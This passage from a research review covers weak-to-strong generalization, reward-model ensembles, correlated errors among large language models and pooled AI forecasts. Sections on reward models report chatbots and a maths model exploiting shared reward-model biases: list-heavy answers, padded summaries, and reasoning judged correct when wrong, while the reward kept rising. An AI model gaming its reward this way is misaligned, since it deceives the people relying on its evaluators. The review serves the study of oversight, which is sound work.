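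When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The fall can't have come from memorizing individual examples, so the student was probably learning the supervisor's regular mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, chosen with true labels, gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point with held-out weak labels raised PGR by only 5 points, about a third of the possible gain.

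Students also agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, which is possible only if they copied some mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, its student is right on 80%, and the two agree on 85%. The student must then have copied the supervisor's mistakes on 15% of all questions, corrected them on 10%, and made new mistakes on 5%, so it copied 60% of the supervisor's mistakes. A second student of the same kind would probably copy many of the same ones.

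Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. This is encouraging for pools of large students, but human mistakes may be easier for future models to copy.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

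The same researchers then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the labels' accuracy fixed. In one experiment, they represented each SciQ science question by a list of numbers from inside a language model and trained simple classifiers on these lists. The supervisor used only the first part of each list and the student used all of it, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly, and it was hardly more accurate. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped labels, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

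A third version added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones. Pooling such students would gain little accuracy, because each one already averages out most of the random mistakes by learning from thousands of labels.

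With full fine-tuning on the language tasks, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or those on which a large model trained on true labels was least confident or most confidently right. Each set of labels was as accurate as a real weak supervisor's, but the students' results varied widely. Students quickly learned the mistakes on long questions, but when the flips were random, they often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 for the original tasks, so a pool of those students would copy the supervisor while using more compute.

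More weak labels don't necessarily help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its model of the problem, a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge to the correct function however many labels it gets. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

Burns and colleagues also kept a running average of one student's parameters during training, but this brought no improvement. The result is rather weak evidence against pooling, because successive versions of one student share nearly all their errors. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but didn't make them more accurate in the end.

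True labels recovered some of what weak training had missed. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned students on weak labels and then fitted a new final layer to true labels. These students averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a final layer fitted to true labels on the original pretrained model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. The weakly trained students evidently contained information about the right answers that wasn't reflected in their outputs, and averaging those outputs wouldn't necessarily recover it.

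### Calibration before pooling

Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, but students trained on such labels are not necessarily calibrated too. Suppose a supervisor is right 75% of the time and has an average confidence of 75%. If a student learns the same level of confidence but is right 84% of the time, it is underconfident by 9 points, and averaging it with similar students can only make this worse. So successful weak-to-strong generalization can cause underconfidence. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, because it often pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues report the students' accuracy and agreement but not their calibration.

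Yao and colleagues did measure calibration error, on the harmless-reply task described earlier. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, with 4,000 examples each for the first round of fine-tuning, the weak labels and the test. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As supervisor size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose.

They explain the U shape with their bound on the gap between the two models' calibration errors. A larger supervisor is more like its student, which tightens the bound, but the supervisor itself may be less well calibrated. This explanation is plausible, but the bound is poor evidence for it because, even apart from the counterexample given earlier, the bound is very loose. An average KL divergence of 0.1 between supervisor and student allows their calibration errors to differ by 0.31, while the smallest supervisors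 had errors of only 0.04 to 0.05, so almost any pattern in the measurements would have been consistent with the bound.

The measurements also don't show whether the larger students were overconfident, as Guo and colleagues' work on image classifiers would suggest, or underconfident, so it is unclear whether averaging would help. Comparing their average confidence with their accuracy would largely answer this.

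### Training students to be confident

The most successful method in Burns and colleagues' language experiments was the confidence term mentioned earlier, which sets this target for each question:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

The student's answer counts as 1 if its probability is in the top half of the current batch of questions and as 0 otherwise. The weight α rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

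The gain came mainly from copying fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, the students agreed more often with the truth than with the supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, this means they copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

The method also changes what averaging will do. The table shows the targets when α is 0.75.

| Weak label | Target if the student leans "yes" | Target if the student leans "no" |
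|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

No target falls between 0.25 and 0.75, so a student that fits its targets will make fairly confident predictions on every example. Sometimes that confidence is justified, as in the earlier example of random flips, where students learned a probability of 0.77 instead of the correct 0.95 and the confidence term would raise it to 0.94. But the term adds just as much confidence when the student is wrong.

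Suppose ten students receive a weak label of 0.6. If six lean "yes" at 0.90 and four lean "no" at 0.15, their average is (6 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.15)/10 = 0.60, so averaging brings the probability back to the weak label. If all ten lean "yes", the average stays at 0.90 and keeps all the confidence the students added. Students that start from the same pretrained model probably lean the same way on most questions, so I would not count on averaging to remove that added confidence.

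 Fitting a temperature to the pool afterwards, with true labels, would be safer.

Xu and colleagues also recommend more confident students, because their theoretical analysis suggests that students with less spread-out predictions gain more over their supervisors. They propose adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the student's prediction, to the usual loss, and report that the combination consistently improved students. For a weak label of 0.6, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also predicts 0.6, while reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts 1. A pool of students trained this way needs the same check on its confidence.

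The benefit of rewarding confidence is less certain for smaller models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21. If the term made no difference, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the five losses must have been larger than the typical gain. Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at roughly these sizes.

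EleutherAI's other changes mostly failed. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. A fresh copy can smooth out irregular errors in the labels but will tend to learn the regular ones, so the result suggests that few of the remaining errors were irregular. If so, a pool of these students wouldn't gain much either. EleutherAI's score measures only how well a model ranks "yes" questions above "no" questions, not how well calibrated its probabilities are.

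### Pools of reward models

A reward model gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person would prefer the first reply. Averaging several models' scores is therefore the same as pooling their preference probabilities logarithmically.

Researchers mostly use such pools to pick the highest-scoring of many replies, or to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring ones. Both methods favour replies whose scores are too high, so errors matter more than they would on randomly chosen questions. Suppose that true quality and scoring error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and we pick the best-scoring of 100 replies. With perfect scores, the chosen reply would be 2.5 standard deviations better than average, but with one model's scores it would be only 1.8 better. With a pool of five models, it would be 1.9 better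 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, and 2.3 better if their errors were independent.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested pools of reward models trained on noisy labels. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of replies. Five much smaller models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiment, learned from the same labels. They differed only in the starting weights of their output layer and the order of the data. In one condition the labels were correct, and in the other the researchers flipped 25% at random.

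They compared the average score with two more cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. When picking the best of up to 12,500 replies, pools improved the final quality over a single model by about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. But with flipped labels, plain averaging eventually picked worse replies as the number of replies grew, even though the average score of the chosen reply kept rising. The cautious rules avoided this decline.

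All five models learned from the same flipped labels, so they shared any chance errors the flips caused. This may be one reason averaging wasn't enough. The cautious rules are useful for choosing replies but don't produce better probabilities, because they lower a score whenever the models disagree, whichever of them is right. The labels also came from a model much larger than the students, and the mistakes in the labels followed no pattern. A weak supervisor with systematic mistakes would be a harder case.

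### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked which kind of variety among models makes a pool better. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For two of the three tasks, the labels were human preferences.

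One task was to choose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one. The models that chose the summaries had 3 billion parameters, and each pool averaged its models' scores.

| Who chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
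| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Changing the fine-tuning seed gained 2.0 points, and changing the pretraining seed gained 4.7. Results were similar with reinforcement learning, where pools of separately pretrained models were also the least likely to end up with worse replies as their scores rose. This matters for weakly supervised students because most people will have copies of one pretrained model rather than several pretrained separately.

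The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a mean of 71.4% on summaries and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Pooling may therefore still help when models have similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

If changing the fine-tuning seed adds little variety, methods that use less compute should do about as well. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared model and got results close to those of three separate reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten output layers on one frozen model, with 20,480 trained parameters in total. Such pools need little more compute than a single model, but their members share everything except the output layer.

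### Mistakes that every member kept

Even different pretraining left many errors in place. Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots against pools of five separately pretrained reward models and looked for changes that all the members rewarded:

- A helpful assistant began to answer in lists. The share of such answers rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post also doubled.
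- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to get wrong but less useful.

In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The labels showed no obvious preference for lists, but most of the reward models developed one. So students can share mistakes that their supervisor didn't make, because they extrapolate from the same labels in the same way.

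The choice of judge also affected the results. The larger reward model in the table was trained on the same preference labels as the models it judged. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels, detected more cases where further training made replies worse. A check against labels from the same source can miss the errors that the whole pool shares.

Later work has found the same problem without human labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems from other models' judgments of its solutions. Using several evaluators smoothed the reward but didn't prevent a collapse. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the pooled reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

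*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of these results. If the reward models' errors cancel on average, a chatbot trained against the pool approaches the best attainable result as the pool grows, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share a bias, the chatbot instead approaches the result that is optimal under their biased average.

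Disagreement between models can't reveal a bias they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out for panels of judges. It also cites work showing that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three students are each wrong on 25% of questions, and the mistakes of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 6.25% of questions, compared with 1.6% if their mistakes were fully independent.

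Few of these studies measure calibration. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does, but for a different purpose. It trains eight reward models so that the share of them preferring a reply matches the share of people who do. The pool matched people's votes better than any single model could by always picking one side. If 70% of people prefer a reply, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a pool in which six of eight members prefer it has an error of 0.0025. But a single model that reported a probability of 0.7 would have no error, so this result doesn't show that a pool is better calibrated than one good probabilistic student. *RewardUQ* (2026) is a more suitable test because it compares reward models by the calibration error of their predicted preference probabilities.

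### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) comes closest to pooling weakly supervised students. Its student is a linear pool of 100 classifiers, all attached to one frozen pretrained model. The classifiers and the pool's weights are trained together so that the pool fits the weak labels. The smallest GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, and AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised two stronger image models.

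The pool had a lower test loss than its supervisor on all four language datasets, and larger students did better. On ImageNet, Burns and colleagues had trained a single classifier with the same supervisor and image model, and it reached 64.2% accuracy. The best pool was more accurate, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju also used a different loss, a reversed KL divergence, so the improvement may not have come from pooling.

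Their theorem gives a reason to use a pool. Under certain assumptions, the student's loss is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, apart from an error that shrinks as the pool grows. This divergence can be measured without true labels, which would make the guarantee convenient. But the theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly. That assumption didn't hold in the experiments, and the divergence consistently overestimated the actual gain.

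The members of this pool also learn together, unlike separately trained students, and this matters for calibration because training can compensate for the confidence that averaging removes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju don't report calibration. They repeated the training from 10 random starting points but averaged the 10 test losses rather than the predictions.

Wen and colleagues' method, described earlier, pools separately trained students, but its PGR is for the whole method, so we can't tell from it how much the pooling contributed or how it affected calibration. Measuring these effects would take little work compared with the experiments already done. Most weak-to-strong studies already have true labels for testing, and many train several students with different seeds, so researchers would only need to save the students' probabilities, average them, and score the result.

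## General-purpose language models: shared errors and pooled forecasts

Researchers in this area take finished language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose training they don't control, and compare or pool their answers. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so averaging a dozen of them reduces random error only about as much as averaging two or three independent models would. Pools of their forecasts still beat the average member. Some pools are too cautious, mostly because the individual models were already too cautious.

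### How alike the mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to correct for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
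|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often. On Helm, a regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared company adds only 2 points. Accuracy matters less on Hugging Face, where the same increase in both models' accuracy adds 5 points, while a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture 8. Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

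This measure is no use for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models always give the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that works for both kinds of question, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities would match. The expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probabilities. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on yes-or-no questions, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 gives a CAPA of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

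Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

However, CAPA also rises with confidence. For example, two identical models that are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions have a CAPA of 0.53 if they always give their chosen answer a probability of 0.9, and a CAPA of 1 if they are always certain, though they make the same mistakes in both cases. Some of the trend could therefore reflect capable models being more confident. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Goel and colleagues found similar trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't use confidence.

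### An effective number of models

The formula for averaging correlated errors converts a correlation into a number of independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

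9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Other studies report similar figures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of standard benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that require a rough numerical estimate.

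| Task | Models in the pool | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| Mixed benchmarks (Chen) | 15 | 0.464 | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 15 | 0.382 | 2.4 |
| Numerical estimates | 15 | 0.591 | 1.6 |

The study of numerical estimates also collected repeated answers from single models. A model's answers to each question varied independently around their average. Averaging many answers removes this variation but leaves the error in the average, and most of that error is shared with other models.

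In Kohli's main experiment, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best one. The vote therefore mainly helped someone who couldn't tell which model was best. On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a standard method to estimate each one's reliability, recovered at most 11% of the loss from correlated errors.

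The correlation matters even more for confidence. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed, so anyone who treated the votes as independent evidence would have been badly overconfident.

Pairwise correlations can also make a pool look safer than it is. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. A vote can't produce the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. Averaging probabilities sometimes can if the question is multiple-choice, because an option that is every model's close second choice can have the highest average, but this can't happen on yes-or-no questions.

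### Why models err together

If every model fails on the hard questions and succeeds on the easy ones, their errors will be correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a standard statistical model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty and each respondent an ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

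But the only evidence of difficulty in these data is which questions the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked almost unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the questions are hard or the models are alike.

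The reason models share errors doesn't affect a pool's accuracy, but it can greatly affect its calibration. If the models all give probabilities near one half on a hard question, the pool will be suitably uncertain, but if they all strongly favor the same wrong answer, it will be confidently wrong. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish these cases, but the choice of wrong answer gives a hint. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which looks more like a shared misconception than guessing. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

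Choosing models from different families helps a little. The table adds results from two 2026 papers. *Hidden Clones* tested 17 models on questions about images. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims. Its figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a model's verdict from its internal activity.

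| Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Image questions | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| True-or-false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The lower correlation barely changed the number of shared mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, two models from one family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind of probe, this overlap rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept a fraction 0.04 + 0.16ρ of them, where ρ is the correlation of their errors. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 therefore reduces the overlap only from 9.8% to 8.2%, and a slightly less accurate partner would cancel that reduction.

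Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without true labels. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. This method avoids Li and Cai's impossibility result because it uses a fact that the weak labels don't contain, namely that exactly one of the claims is true. But it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as students that have learned a supervisor's systematic mistake may well do.

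None of these studies shows how much shared error a common supervisor would add. Models from different companies learned from much of the same web text, have similar architectures and went through similar fine-tuning. No study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Students of one supervisor would often share a pretrained model as well as labels, so their errors are probably more correlated than the 0.4 or so in these tables. Measuring the supervisor's effect would require training the same pretrained models twice, once on one supervisor's labels and once on labels from several supervisors, and comparing the error correlations.

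### Supervisors that differ from their students

Goel and colleagues studied one effect of similarity on weakly supervised training. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' experiments. Before training, they used CAPA to measure the similarity between each supervisor and student. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

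That figure overstates the importance of similarity. A student that starts much less accurate than its supervisor on some task will differ from it and have more to learn. The correlation was −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy, so similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

They also compared each weakly supervised student with a copy trained on true labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from the supervisor that the copy hadn't learned from true labels.

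| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated limit if the student used both kinds of knowledge | 89.2% |

The PGR from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or 0.46. The last row suggests that the usual ceiling is too low when the supervisor has information the student lacks. It also gives a reason to prefer supervisors whose pretraining differs from the student's, even if they are no more accurate.

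### Pooling forecasts of real events

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of pooling with twelve models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They asked each model three times about 31 upcoming events and took the median of all the answers. The median had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a crowd of 925 people on Metaculus. The twelve models' own scores averaged 0.23, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. With so few questions, the comparison with people could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08.

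Schoenegger and colleagues call the pool overconfident, meaning that it predicted "yes" too often. The models' average forecast was 57%, while 45% of the events happened. This is a different fault from giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and it needs a different correction. Extremizing from one half would raise a 57% forecast, when it should be lower.

Pooling can still help when models' errors are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18, independent models, and Spiro calls them a single oracle with noise. But Spiro computes each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors correlate partly because all three models share the same outcome. For example, if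 an event with a true probability of 30% happens, three perfect forecasters will each record an error of −0.7.

Based on the reported figures, the pool should do better than one would expect from the 1.18. The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, an average of 0.175. Their correlations and average biases imply a disagreement V of about 0.026, so the plain average of their forecasts would score about 0.150. That is better than the best single model but much worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084. All these model scores are probably too good, since Spiro estimates that the models may already have learned the answers to 27% of the questions.

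Newer models also give similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, pooled forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they fine-tuned for forecasting. They used a linear pool, limited to between 0.05 and 0.95, and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. They scored the results with a rescaled log loss that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

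The best combination took two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it made the combination 1.7 points worse because its forecasts differed more from the others. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made the combination less than 0.1 points worse, since either could substitute for the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gains. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that simply choosing the most dissimilar models didn't consistently improve forecasts.

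### Correcting the average

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that pools several runs of one model. Each run searches the news independently and gives a probability. The paper reports that language models hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, and suggests that fine-tuning on human feedback may be the cause. To correct this, the system multiplies the log-odds of the average by √3, or about 1.73. The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

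| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, correction fitted to an older set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Extremizing improved the Brier score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 that averaging gained over a single run. By the identity, this gain from averaging means that it lowered O by only 0.0084. If averaging had caused all the underconfidence, correcting it would have improved the Brier score by well under 0.001, so the single runs must already have been very underconfident.

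Neyman and Roughgarden derived the factor of √3 for large groups of experts with different evidence. Ten runs of one model are nothing like that, and the factor worked here because it happened to be about right for this model's hedging. The superforecasters' median needed a similar factor, 1.72, and Alur and colleagues' system stayed ahead of the median after both received the same correction.

The same factor made another set of forecasts less accurate, so a factor that suits one pool of language models may not suit another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to the average of an ensemble of language models, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts of an event and of its opposite also became less consistent with each other, with the squared error up by 61%. The ensemble's forecasts were presumably less hedged than Alur and colleagues', or more often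 on the wrong side of one half.

A more flexible correction also shifts the log-odds up or down, which could remove a lean towards "yes". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one factor and one shift to all its forecasts, plus another shift for each of the nine sources of ForecastBench questions. A penalty keeps these extra shifts small so that sources with few answers don't get extreme corrections. The equivalent for weakly supervised students would be a separate shift for each type of question on which the supervisor may be biased, but fitting these shifts would require more true labels.

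The best systems are now close to the best human forecasters, though how close depends on the questions. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues' system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. In June 2026, Aitchison and colleagues still described the top systems as approaching superforecasters' accuracy. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average, with about a third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market, scored 0.106, better than either alone, evidently because the system made different mistakes from the market's traders.
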